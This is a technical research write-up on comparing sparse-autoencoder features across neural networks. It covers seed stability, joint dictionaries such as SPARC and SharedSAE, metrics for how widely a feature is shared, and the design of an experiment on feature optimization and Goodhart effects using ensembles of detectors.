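Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained from different seeds on Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, shared only 30% of their latents. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M, the share was 42%. Each comparison used a single model, so the unmatched latents are not evidence of differences between models. Adding seeds reduced the unmatched share slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents still appeared in only one. The curve fitted to this decline levels off above zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unmatched however many SAEs were trained.

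Many unmatched latents had a clear meaning. One responded to definite articles and other words typical of legal and formal text, and this description scored 0.91 out of 1 on an automatic test. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.27 with it and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher with only the second SAE would have wrongly concluded that the model had no feature for legal wording.

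Gerasimov and colleagues put a number on this for each latent. They took one of their 96 SAEs as the anchor and counted how many of the other $N=95$ contained a latent with a similar direction:

$$\hat{p}_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\,\cos\big(\mathbf{e}_i^{(0)},\mathbf{e}_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i^{(0)}$ is the direction of latent $i$ in the anchor, $\mathbf{e}_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in SAE $k$, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $\hat{p}_i$ estimates the latent's reappearance probability. A latent is stable if $\hat{p}_i\ge 0.95$, meaning it reappears in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs, and unstable if $\hat{p}_i\le 0.05$, meaning it reappears in at most four. In the main set-up, 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable and the rest lay in between. Longer training reduced the unstable share,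 but only to a plateau of about 8%.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE. An older type, which penalizes the sum of the activations instead of keeping the $k$ largest, had almost no unstable latents (0.3%), but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK type. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable latents, so stability distinguished that network from a trained GPT-2. Automatic descriptions did not reliably distinguish the two, because latents from the random network could still score well. A plausible description of a dog latent is therefore weak evidence that the latent reflects something the network learned.

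These misses could distort the dog experiment. Suppose that networks A and B have exactly the same features and that any SAE run finds a given feature with probability 0.75, roughly the average reappearance rate. A quarter of A's latents would then have no match in B's SAE, and a researcher who ignored the misses would wrongly call all of them model-specific. Training five SAEs on B would help less than this average suggests, because some features are missed much more often than others. If every feature had a 0.75 chance of being found in each run, all five SAEs would miss a given feature only about once in a thousand times. But a latent with a reappearance probability of 0.05 turns up in at least one of five further runs less than a quarter of the time.

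Some of the unstable latents seem to describe the same thing in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of the unstable latents in an SAE occupy a smaller part of the activation space than those of the stable ones. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions uses, was about 59–65% of the maximum, compared with 80–81% for the stable latents. The subspace spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other SAEs well, even though the individual latents did not match.

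Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial 32-dimensional data made from 100 planted features, of which 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The 20 directions are nearly interchangeable because a few of them are enough to describe any point in the plane, so each run can settle on a different few. The result shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents but, as the researchers acknowledge, not that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

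One SAE might divide a plane of variation among dogs into "long coat" and "small body", and another into "terrier" and "spaniel". No latent in the first would match one in the second, although both SAEs describe the same variation, so it would be a mistake to call "terrier" specific to one network.

Pooling several SAEs per model before comparing models can reduce the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of SAEs trained with different random seeds, removed near-duplicates, built a new SAE from the latents most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Cross-model matching could start from such a dictionary for each network, so that fewer matches would be missed because of the seed.

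### Training one dictionary on several models

A joint dictionary removes the need to match features across models, because each latent has the same index in every model. Joint-dictionary methods differ mainly in how they decide which latents are active.

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It adds up contributions from all the models' activations at the same position to get one list of latent activations, and then reconstructs each model from that list:

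$$\mathbf{z}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{m}\mathbf{W}_{enc}^{m}\mathbf{h}^{m}+\mathbf{b}\Big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{m}=\mathbf{W}_{dec}^{m}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}^{m}$$

A crosscoder gives each latent a separate direction in each model. If that direction is long in one model and has almost zero length in the other, the latent belongs to the first model only. Crosscoders have become the standard tool for finding what fine-tuning changed in a model. They are less convenient for the dog experiment because $\mathbf{z}$ depends on all the models together, so network A has no separate dog-latent activation that a search could maximize.

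The universal SAE of Thasarathan and colleagues has no such problem, since each model can produce a code on its own. For each batch of training data, the procedure is as follows:

1. Pick one model $i$ at random.
2. Encode that model's activations and keep the $k$ largest latents at each position. This gives a matrix $Z$ with one row per position.
3. Use every model's decoder to reconstruct that model's activations from the same $Z$.
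4. Add up the errors over all models and update only the encoder and decoder of model $i$.

With $H^j$ for model $j$'s activations and $D^j$ for its decoder, the total error is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j}\lVert H^{j}-ZD^{j}\rVert_F$$

Training favours latents that the models have in common, because a latent helps most when it is useful for reconstructing every model's activations. On the three vision models, reconstructing a model's activations from its own code explained 59–77% of the variance, compared with 25–45% from another model's code, so the models share a good deal but far from everything.

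Thasarathan and colleagues compared this dictionary with separate SAEs trained on each model. Only 23% of the directions for SigLIP, 26% for DinoV2 and 38% for the standard vision transformer had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Cosine similarity is valid here because each comparison is within one model. They conclude that joint training may find concepts that separate training doesn't. But two separately trained SAEs can learn very different features, so a second SAE with a new seed would have been a more informative baseline than the random directions they used.

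Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, criticize the universal SAE because nothing forces the models to activate the same latents for the same input. SPARC does force them. Each model's encoder computes a score $\mathbf{q}^m$ for every latent, SPARC adds the scores up, and the $k$ latents with the highest totals become the active set for all the models:

$$I=\mathrm{TopK}_k\Big(\sum_m\mathbf{q}^m\Big),\qquad z_i^m=\begin{cases}\max(q_i^m,0)&\text{if } i\in I\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

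Every model keeps its own activation strengths, but the choice of latents is common. The loss also has a cross-reconstruction term, which asks the code from each model to reconstruct the others:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_m E\big(\mathbf{h}^m,D_m(\mathbf{z}^m)\big)+\lambda\sum_{m\neq m'}E\big(\mathbf{h}^{m'},D_{m'}(\mathbf{z}^{m})\big)$$

where $E$ is a normalized squared error and $D_m$ is the decoder of model $m$. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues applied SPARC to a vision model and to the image and text halves of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. With common selection, 84.4% of the 8,192 latents were active in all three and the others in none. When each model selected its own latents, with the same loss, 48.8% were active in only some of the three. On their score for whether a latent stands for the same concept everywhere, SPARC reached 0.80 and the universal SAE 0.22.

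SharedSAE, from September 2026, changes the vote. The four language models' activations differ in size by up to three orders of magnitude, so in a plain sum the loudest model wins. In a trial with raw votes, Gemma supplied 93% of the total. Ognev and colleagues therefore divide each model's scores by their overall size before adding them. With $\mathbf{a}^m$ for the scores after setting negative ones to zero, the active set is

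$$I=\begin{cases}\mathrm{TopK}_k\Big(\sum_m \mathbf{a}^m/\lVert\mathbf{a}^m\rVert\Big)&\text{half of the time}\\[4pt]\mathrm{TopK}_k(\mathbf{a}^u),\ u\text{ a random model}&\text{the other half}\end{cases}$$

With normalized votes, each of the four models supplied about a quarter of the total. Using a single random voter trains the dictionary to work when only one model is running. In a trial run, Gemma's own selection explained 73% of the variance in its activations with the random voter and 16% without it. As in SPARC, each model's code must also reconstruct the other models' activations, after a correction for scale.

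Kim and colleagues (2026) tried a related approach without sparse latents. According to Ognev and colleagues, it gives each model a pair of linear adapters, one into and one out of a single fixed activation space. This lets several models use the same tools, but it provides no individual features to sort into groups, and Kim and colleagues did not test how far the models actually share the space.

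### When the selection rule creates the agreement

Joint selection makes models appear to use the same latents even when separate selection would give different ones. Take two models, two latents and $k=1$. At some position, model A's scores for the latents are 9 and 1, and model B's are 0.5 and 2. The sums are 9.5 and 3, so in the final activations the first latent is active in both models and the second is zero in both, although selection on model B alone would have picked the second. Scaling each model's scores to unit length before summing gives 1.24 and 1.08, so the first latent is still selected.

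The effect on correlations is just as large. Suppose joint selection picks a latent at 4 of 100 positions, where model A's activations are 2, 2, 3 and 3 and model B's are 2, 3, 2 and 3. The correlation is zero over those four positions but 0.96 over all 100, because joint selection forces both models' activations to be zero at the other 96.

The remedy is to let each model select its own latents and then compare them. Ognev and colleagues measured how strongly each latent's activations correlated between every pair of the four language models under both conditions, and how well each method reconstructed the activations.

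| Method | Variance explained in each model | Variance explained from another model's code | Median correlation, joint selection | Median correlation, each model selecting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.831 | – | – | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.749 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.640 | – | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.663 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | – | – | – |

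The first column gives the result when one model does the selecting, where the method allows it. SPARC explained 0.732 with joint selection. The matched SAEs score 0.43 here and 0.45 above because the two figures come from text samples of different sizes.

SPARC looks better than SharedSAE under joint selection, but its median correlation falls to zero when each model selects its own latents. Even then, at a typical position, the four models shared 49 of their 128 selected latents (59 for SharedSAE). Gemma on its own used only 7,719 of the 32,768 latents, while each of the other models used about 23,000 to 31,000. The latents Gemma used correlated at 0.74 to 0.77 between Gemma and each of the others. The many rarely used latents outside this group did not correlate at all, which pulls the median down to zero. SPARC's shared core is therefore about a quarter of its dictionary, although joint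 selection makes the whole dictionary look shared.

SharedSAE's 0.79 is more convincing, but it is also partly a product of training. The loss rewards each encoder for a code that the other models can use, and for half of the training all of them had to use the choice of a single model. In an earlier version of the set-up, removing the cross-reconstruction term lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. A match between two separately trained SAEs is therefore stronger evidence that both models learned the feature independently, even if such matches are fewer and weaker. However, a linear encoder cannot produce a feature that the activations don't contain, so a high correlation does show that both models contain the information.

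There are also reasons to be cautious about the comparison between methods. SharedSAE's developers ran it themselves, and they had to rewrite the universal SAE because no code was available to them. Both competing methods were designed for images, and SPARC's encoders never learned to select features independently.

### Scores for how widely models use a latent

There are several ways to measure whether a latent in a joint dictionary is shared. For $M$ models, let $n_m$ be the number of positions at which the latent is active in model $m$, and let $c$ be the number of positions at which it is active in all $M$ models.

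Firing entropy, which Thasarathan and colleagues use, measures how evenly the activity is spread over the models:

$$\mathrm{FE}=-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\log p_m,\qquad p_m=\frac{n_m}{\sum_{j}n_j}$$

It is 1 if all the models use the latent equally often and 0 if only one does. Co-fire proportion, from the same paper, is the share of one model's activity that coincides with activity in all the others:

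$$\mathrm{CFP}^{(m)}=\frac{c}{n_m}$$

It has a separate value for each model. The effective number of models, from Ognev and colleagues, is

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_m n_m\big)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2}$$

and runs from 1, if a single model uses the latent, to $M$, if all use it equally often. They compute the counts with each model selecting alone.

The scores can disagree, as four invented latents in three models, A, B and C, show.

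| Latent | $n_A$ | $n_B$ | $n_C$ | $c$ | FE | $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ | CFP for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 2.00 | 0, 0, undefined |
| 4 | 180 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0.36 | 1.23 | 0.04, 0.80, 0.80 |

For latent 4, the shares are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so the entropy is $(0.095+0.150+0.150)/\log 3=0.36$, and $N_{\mathrm{eff}}=200^2/(180^2+10^2+10^2)=1.23$.

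Latents 1 and 2 have the same firing entropy and the same effective number of models ($N_{\mathrm{eff}}$), but latent 2 is almost never active in all three models on the same input. It might stand for dogs in A, wheels in B and grass in C. These two metrics measure how evenly the models use a latent, not whether they use it for the same thing. Only the co-fire proportion separates the two latents. As a baseline, a latent that is active independently on 1% of positions in each model has an expected co-fire proportion of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.

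Latent 4 shows why the co-fire proportion has to be computed separately for each model. Its proportions in B and C make it look shared, but when it fires in A, it usually doesn't fire in the other two. This could happen if it fires on all animals in A but only on dogs in B and C. Latent 3 has a co-fire proportion of zero because it never fires in C, even if it always fires in A and B together, so a researcher interested in partial sharing also has to compute the score for pairs of models.

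In the universal SAE with 6,144 latents, Thasarathan and colleagues found over 1,000 latents at the maximum firing entropy and a second cluster near 0.6. A latent that two of the three models use equally and the third never uses has an entropy of 0.63, so the second cluster is probably mostly features that two models share. The models agreed on individual inputs much less often. Only the 100 or so most important latents were active in all three models at once for more than half of their activity, and the average co-fire proportion was between 0.27 and 0.34, depending on the model. Few latents had very low entropy. Those that only DinoV2 used included latents for lines converging towards a vanishing point and for scenes tilted to the left or right, which would be natural candidates for the model-specific group.

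Usage scores can also be high by chance. Ognev and colleagues shuffled each model's latents among others that the model used about equally often, which destroys any real correspondence. Two scores for balanced use still came out at 3.65 and 3.43 out of 4, compared with 3.88 and 3.90 without shuffling. That difference is too small for such a score to show, on its own, that a particular latent recurs across models.

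### Tests before calling a feature shared or model-specific

Many of the errors above have a cheap check. A researcher who wants to put the dog feature in the shared group could ask for the following:

- The match disappears when the pairing is wrong. In the same shuffling test, the typical correlation fell to about zero, and the four models agreed on about 3 of their 128 active latents instead of 59.
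- The correlation is high by the standard of two SAEs trained on the same model, and the models select their latents separately. The matching inputs should include those where the latent is strongest. For a typical SharedSAE latent, 31.5 of the 50 strongest positions coincided between two models, compared with 13.5 for separate SAEs matched afterwards and none by chance.
- The match survives on other data. Ognev and colleagues repeated their tests on Wikipedia text, which had played no part in training the dictionary, and the sharedness scores hardly changed. Both collections are English prose, though, so a feature tied to that kind of text would pass.
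- A model that took no part in building the dictionary also has the feature. They left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, froze it, and fitted only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. Its latents correlated with those of the other models as well as in the full dictionary (0.785). The fitting steers the new encoder towards latents that the other three had chosen, so the test shows that the fourth model contains the information in a simple form, but not that an SAE trained on it alone would have found the same latent.
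- The models use the feature in a similar way, if the experiment depends on what a latent does to the output and not only on when it is active. This agreement was weaker: scores for a latent's effect on the output correlated at 0.48 between models.

Calling a feature model-specific needs at least as much evidence, because it means claiming that the other models lack the feature. With a sample of 20,000 positions, 1,397 SharedSAE latents seemed to belong to a single model. With 100,000 positions, only 305 of those still did, while 497 turned out to be shared and 593 were too rare in every model to classify. The larger sample also turned up new candidates, 1,144 in all.

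Ognev and colleagues then took the 66 candidates whose activations correlated least across models and looked at the encoders' raw scores, before any selection. In 41 cases, other models also responded to the inputs that activated the latent most strongly, but too weakly for the latent to make the top $k$. One more case showed a weak response. That left 24 of the 32,768 latents with a response in only one model, and 21 of them belonged to Gemma, the model with the most extreme activation sizes. Joint training favours latents that all the models can use, so this small count is weak evidence about how many unusual features the models have. But a joint dictionary of this kind can't supply a sizable group of model-specific features, so those have to come from SAEs trained on one model at a time, with several seeds for every model in the comparison.

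## Choosing features and objectives for a fair comparison

Matching separates latents that recur in several independently trained networks from latents that appear in only one. The two groups differ in more than sharedness, so running the search on a random sample from each would not isolate its effect. If the shared latents are also more frequent, more abstract or more accurate, any of these could explain a difference in how often the search goes wrong.

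### How the two lists differ

The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found are likely to end up in the model-specific list, because a latent that most SAE runs miss has little chance of a match in a second network. Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%) and respond to different things. For example, one unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tor", and one stable latent responds to "no longer" and similar negations. Among latents with reasonably accurate automatic explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 test latents as stable or unstable from the explanations alone.

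Unstable latents also contribute less to the model's predictions. The researchers deleted latents from the SAE's reconstruction, fed the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. They deleted four unstable latents for every stable one because the unstable latents were less active, but deleting the unstable ones still harmed prediction much less.

In vision models, Thasarathan and colleagues found a similar link between sharedness and importance. They measured a latent's importance by its energy, meaning how much it contributes on average to the reconstruction:

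$$\mathrm{Energy}(k)=\lVert\bar z_k\,\mathbf{d}_k\rVert^2=(\omega_k\,\mu_k)^2\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_k\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar z_k$ is the latent's average activation and $\mathbf{d}_k$ is its direction. The second form splits the average activation into the firing rate $\omega_k$ and the average strength $\mu_k$ when the latent fires. Across all latents, energy had a correlation of 0.63 with the number of times all three models activated the latent on the same input. Among latents with more than 1,000 such joint activations, the correlation was 0.89. The researchers conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. But a latent that fires often has both higher energy and more opportunities for joint activation, so part of the correlation comes from how the two quantities are defined, and it can't separate how widely a latent is shared from how often it fires.

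Some model-specific features are nontrivial and meaningful. Besides the latents for vanishing points and tilted scenes, DinoV2 had its own latents for groups of objects at different depths, ground that slopes uphill, the top faces of boxes and the rims of domes. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute them to DinoV2's training, which rewards consistent representations of different views of one image and has the model fill in hidden patches. Depth is a real property of the world, so these latents are an awkward case for the hypothesis. A network may fail to learn a natural abstraction because its training task doesn't require it. If DinoV2's depth latents proved robust to optimization, that would suggest that sharedness is a poor test of whether a feature tracks something real in the world, even if such features are robust.

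### What to match

The usual remedy is to pair each shared latent with a model-specific latent that has similar properties otherwise. Four properties seem most important to match, and an experimenter can measure all of them on ordinary data before starting any search.

An SAE latent that is off gives no gradient, so a search from random pixels may never make progress on a latent that rarely fires. Optimizing the encoder's raw score, before the SAE sets the weaker latents to zero, avoids this problem. The experimenter should still match firing rates between shared and model-specific latents, because rare latents have fewer examples to define what they track.

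In the objective $a(x)-\lambda R(x)$, doubling every activation has the same effect on the best image as halving the penalty weight $\lambda$, so a latent with larger activations unintentionally gets a weaker naturalness penalty. Dividing each latent's activation by its standard deviation on ordinary inputs, or by a high percentile of its activations, puts the latents on a common scale.

Abstraction level is harder to measure. For text, people or a language model could sort the explanations into spelling, word, phrase and topic. For images, the categories might be colour, texture, part and object. Gerasimov and colleagues' test with GPT-5 suggests a way to check the matching. If the matching is good, a model that reads only the explanations should do no better than chance at guessing which latents are shared.

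Finally, both latents should detect the same labelled concept equally well. Ideally, a shared dog latent and a model-specific dog latent would separate photographs with dogs from photographs without them at the same accuracy. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) took a similar precaution with whole networks in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. Most of their comparisons of image classifiers included only models with 74–78% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, so that differences in accuracy would not be mistaken for effects of the training method.

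Reward models (networks that score a language model's answers) can be equally accurate on ordinary data and still differ under optimization. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size. Within each group, accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on two of the three tasks, when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

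However, matching can hide a real difference between shared and model-specific latents. Suppose the hypothesis is right, and shared latents are more robust because they detect dogs more accurately. Pairing each one with an equally accurate model-specific latent would then remove the difference the experiment is looking for. Matching on frequency, abstraction or importance raises the same problem, since a summary that many learners arrive at would plausibly be high in all three.

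The matched latents can also be unrepresentative of their groups. In Gerasimov and colleagues' data, about 42 of 1,020 unstable latents (4%) had an explanation that mentions a phrase, compared with about 2,100 of 6,547 stable ones (32%). A comparison limited to phrase latents would leave out most of both groups. If a model-specific latent is picked for its unusually high accuracy, some of that accuracy is probably luck, so the experimenter should measure it again on new photographs.

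Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much 38 language models differ in the meaning of their answers and in how much sequential structure a compression program finds in common between them. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79. With the models' ability held fixed, difference in meaning had almost no association with shared failures (−0.02). With the compression measure also held fixed, the association became +0.16, as if models with more different answers shared more failures. Tieman and Markou caution that this figure describes only the part of the meaning measure left after the control, about 37% of its rank variance. Similarly, a comparison of shared and model-specific features fully matched on frequency, abstraction and accuracy would describe only the part of sharedness unrelated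 to those properties.

It seems best to report the unmatched difference first, then add the matching variables one at a time, with accuracy last. The unmatched result is useful for choosing which features to optimize, while the matched result shows whether sharedness provides information beyond the other measurements.

### A shared feature and an averaged objective

Using a shared feature is different from averaging the search over several models, though people often confuse the two. Sharedness describes how the feature was found. An experimenter can take a dog latent that recurs in ten networks and optimize its activation in only one of them, so the other nine have no influence on the image. Thasarathan and colleagues took this approach, optimizing a separate image for each model. Some of their images for a latent that responds to brown grass contained birds, so even a shared latent can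 have quirks in a particular model. Averaging changes the search objective, and it might help even if natural abstractions did not exist.

An experiment that compares an averaged shared latent with a single model-specific one changes both things at once. Five arms would keep them apart.

| Arm | Score that the search raises | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-specific | One model's own dog latent | – | – |
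| Shared, one model | The shared dog latent in that same model | Model-specific | Sharedness |
| Shared, averaged | The mean of the shared latent over $M$ models | Shared, one model | Averaging over models |
| Shared, minimum | The lowest value of the shared latent over $M$ models | Shared, averaged | Protection against one faulty model |
| Within-model average | The mean of $M$ different dog detectors in one model | Shared, averaged | What separate training runs add |

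No arm averages a model-specific latent over several models, because by definition the other models have no counterpart. The within-model average partly fills this gap by combining several detectors from one model. These could be dog latents from SAEs with different seeds, or simple classifiers trained on different photographs to detect dogs from the same layer's activations. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) made a similar comparison for language models, between three separate reward models and one reward model with three linear outputs. Both clearly beat a single reward model and reached similar true quality. This result makes the within-model arm a strong alternative to averaging across models, at least for reward models that start from the same kind of pretrained network.

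The design uses the minimum score across models because a mean is easy to exploit. Suppose a noise pattern scores 9 in one model and 0 in three others, while a real dog scores 2 in all four. The mean is 2.25 for the noise and 2 for the dog, so optimizing the mean favors the noise. The minimum is 0 for the noise and 2 for the dog, so optimizing the minimum favors the dog. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the minimum protects against overestimates as long as at least one model does not overestimate. They also tested a compromise, the mean minus a multiple of the variance between models. With a multiplier of 0.5, the noise pattern scores about −5.3 and the dog still scores 2.

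Taking a minimum makes sense only if the models' scores are on the same scale. If one model's dog latent ranges from 0 to 100 and another's from 0 to 1, the lower value nearly always comes from the second model, so the search effectively optimizes against that model alone. Reward models have a related problem because training fixes their scores only up to a constant that can differ for every prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the minimum and the median are then meaningless, and add a term to the training loss that pulls the scores for each pair of answers towards a sum of zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead subtracts an estimate of each model's average score for the prompt before taking the minimum. For latents, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation on ordinary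 inputs should be enough.

The arms also need the same search algorithm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, KL divergence gave clean trends within one optimization method, but different methods used very different amounts of KL for the same gain. Equal numbers of steps would not guarantee equal optimization pressure either. When four models disagree about which pixels to change, their average gradient is smaller than a single model's, so a search on the average may move less per step.

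### What averaging does to the error

The case for averaging rests on work on groups of networks. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) traces the practice of training several networks on different subsets of the data to Hansen and Salamon in 1990. The usual explanation for why this works is that the networks don't all make the same mistakes. The benefit for optimization can be worked out in a simple model.

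Let $V$ be the true value, here how doglike the image is, and let each of $M$ detectors give $P_m=V+E_m$. Every error $E_m$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$, is independent of $V$, and has correlation $r$ with each of the other errors. The average score is $\bar P=V+\bar E$, where $\bar E$ is the average error. Its variance adds up $M$ variances of size $s^2$ and $M(M-1)$ covariances of size $rs^2$, all divided by $M^2$:

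$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar E)=\frac{Ms^2+M(M-1)\,rs^2}{M^2}=s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

The term $(1-r)/M$ shrinks as the experimenter adds detectors, but the term $r$ stays. If the errors are perfectly correlated, averaging does nothing.

If $V$ and the errors also follow normal distributions and $V$ has mean zero, the expected true value at a given score follows from the formula for regressional Goodhart in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, with the averaged error in place of a single one:

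$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid\bar P=p]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right)}\;p$$

The fraction, or real share, is the part of any gain in the score that is a gain in the true value. For $\mathrm{Var}(V)=1$ and $s^2=1$, it is as follows.

| Detectors | Error variance, $r=0$ | Real share, $r=0$ | Error variance, $r=0.5$ | Real share, $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
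| 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.94 | 0.531 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

With one detector, half of any gain is real. With four detectors whose errors are independent, the real share rises to 0.80. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to 0.62, and adding more detectors can't raise it above 0.67. So finding models with less correlated errors soon matters more than adding more models.

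These shares compare the arms at the same score, which exaggerates the benefit somewhat. An average of four detectors varies less than a single detector, so it is harder to push to the same score. If the search instead reaches three standard deviations above the mean in every arm, the expected true value is 2.12 with one detector, 2.68 with four independent ones and 2.35 with four at $r=0.5$. Experimenters should decide in advance whether equal pressure means the same score or the same number of standard deviations above the mean.

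In this model, sharedness can help a single detector only by lowering $s^2$, whereas averaging works through $M$ and $r$. If the shared dog latent has $s^2=0.5$ and the model-specific one has $s^2=1$, their real shares are 0.67 and 0.50. Averaging over four models with $s^2=1$ and independent errors would raise the share to 0.80 even if sharedness had no effect. Comparing an averaged shared latent with a single model-specific one is therefore weak evidence about natural abstractions. Matching on accuracy roughly equalizes $s^2$, so the two single-model arms should then tie. Any remaining gap would have to come from inputs unlike the ordinary ones, where this model no longer applies.

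The independence of $V$ and the errors is a strong assumption. If dogs usually appear on grass and the detector also responds to grass, images with more dog in them also have more error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that, when the value and error are normally distributed, a larger positive covariance between them lowers the expected true value if the value varies more than the error. In the example with four otherwise independent detectors, a covariance of 0.2 between the value and each error lowers the real share from 0.80 to 0.73.

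Under the simple model, the true value can only rise with the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, however, true quality rose at first and then fell as the reward model's score increased. The paper attributes this either to noise that violated the assumptions or to other kinds of Goodhart effect, mainly the extremal kind. If pictures in the dog experiment became less doglike while the activation kept rising, the real share would no longer describe the results.

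### When one large error dominates

Even with independent errors, the formula can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than under any exponential distribution. When a sum of heavy-tailed quantities is large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, whereas a large sum of normal quantities usually comes from several fairly big ones.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model strong optimization by keeping only the cases whose score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold without limit. They prove that the expected value falls back to its ordinary average if the error is independent of the value, meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value. The highest-scoring images would then be no more doglike than images chosen without looking at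 the score. If the error has a light enough tail and the value has no upper limit, the expected value instead grows without limit.

When errors are heavy-tailed, a strong enough search still ends up selecting very large errors even after averaging. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is about $t^{-3}$ for large $t$. The variance is finite, so the formula for $\mathrm{Var}(\bar E)$ still holds. But the mean of four such independent errors can exceed $t$ because just one of them exceeds $4t$, which has a probability of about $4\,(4t)^{-3}=t^{-3}/16$. Averaging makes very large errors 16 times rarer, but their probability falls off at the same rate as before.

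The minimum does much better here. It exceeds $t$ only if all four errors do. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is about $(t^{-3})^4=t^{-12}$. That tail is still heavy, so catastrophic failure remains possible in the limit, but the search would have to go much further to reach it. The protection disappears if the models share the error, as they might if a noise pattern affects all networks of one architecture.

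It is unknown whether single features have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models' scores on tens of thousands of sampled texts, and also searched directly for texts that one of the models scored highly. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests the errors are too, although one of the samples was ambiguous. The researchers also think that errors and value are probably not independent in practice. An experimenter could examine the tails of each latent's activation the same way, but sampling ordinary inputs is a weak test because a gradient search can find inputs that random sampling would never produce.

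Experiments on text rewards give mixed evidence on whether to optimize the mean or the minimum, so the dog experiment should include both. Coste and colleagues used best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. When a quarter of the reward models' training labels were wrong, optimizing the mean eventually reduced true quality, but optimizing the minimum did not. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall than the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation.

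### How independent the models are

The correlation $r$ depends on how the networks were produced, so the experiment needs to vary this as a second factor alongside the arms. Networks can differ only in their random seed, or also in their training data, architecture or objective. These differences roughly rank the networks by independence, from copies with different seeds to networks that have little in common except the world they model.

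Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured how differences between models affect the overlap in their errors, using 82 image models. They compared a standard network, ResNet-50, with models that differed in seed, then in training settings such as the learning rate, then in architecture, then in objective, and finally in dataset. For each pair, they counted the test images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly. The count rose at each step, so errors became less correlated. ResNet-50 (76.5% accurate) and ALIGN, a model from the final step trained on captioned images (75.5%), reached 83.4% when combined.

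The steps can't be fully separated, because a new architecture often needs new training settings. The pairs with the least correlated errors also tended to differ in both objective and dataset. Changing the data can mean drawing a fresh sample from the same source or using a collection that somebody else gathered in a different way, and the second probably makes much more difference. Distant models may also have different strengths. CLIP, another model trained on captioned images, did better than ResNet-50 on human-made objects but worse on nature. A dog latent in CLIP may therefore have a larger error than one in ResNet-50, and an average over both would have a lower $r$ but a higher $s^2$. So the experimenter has to recheck detection accuracy for every model in an average.

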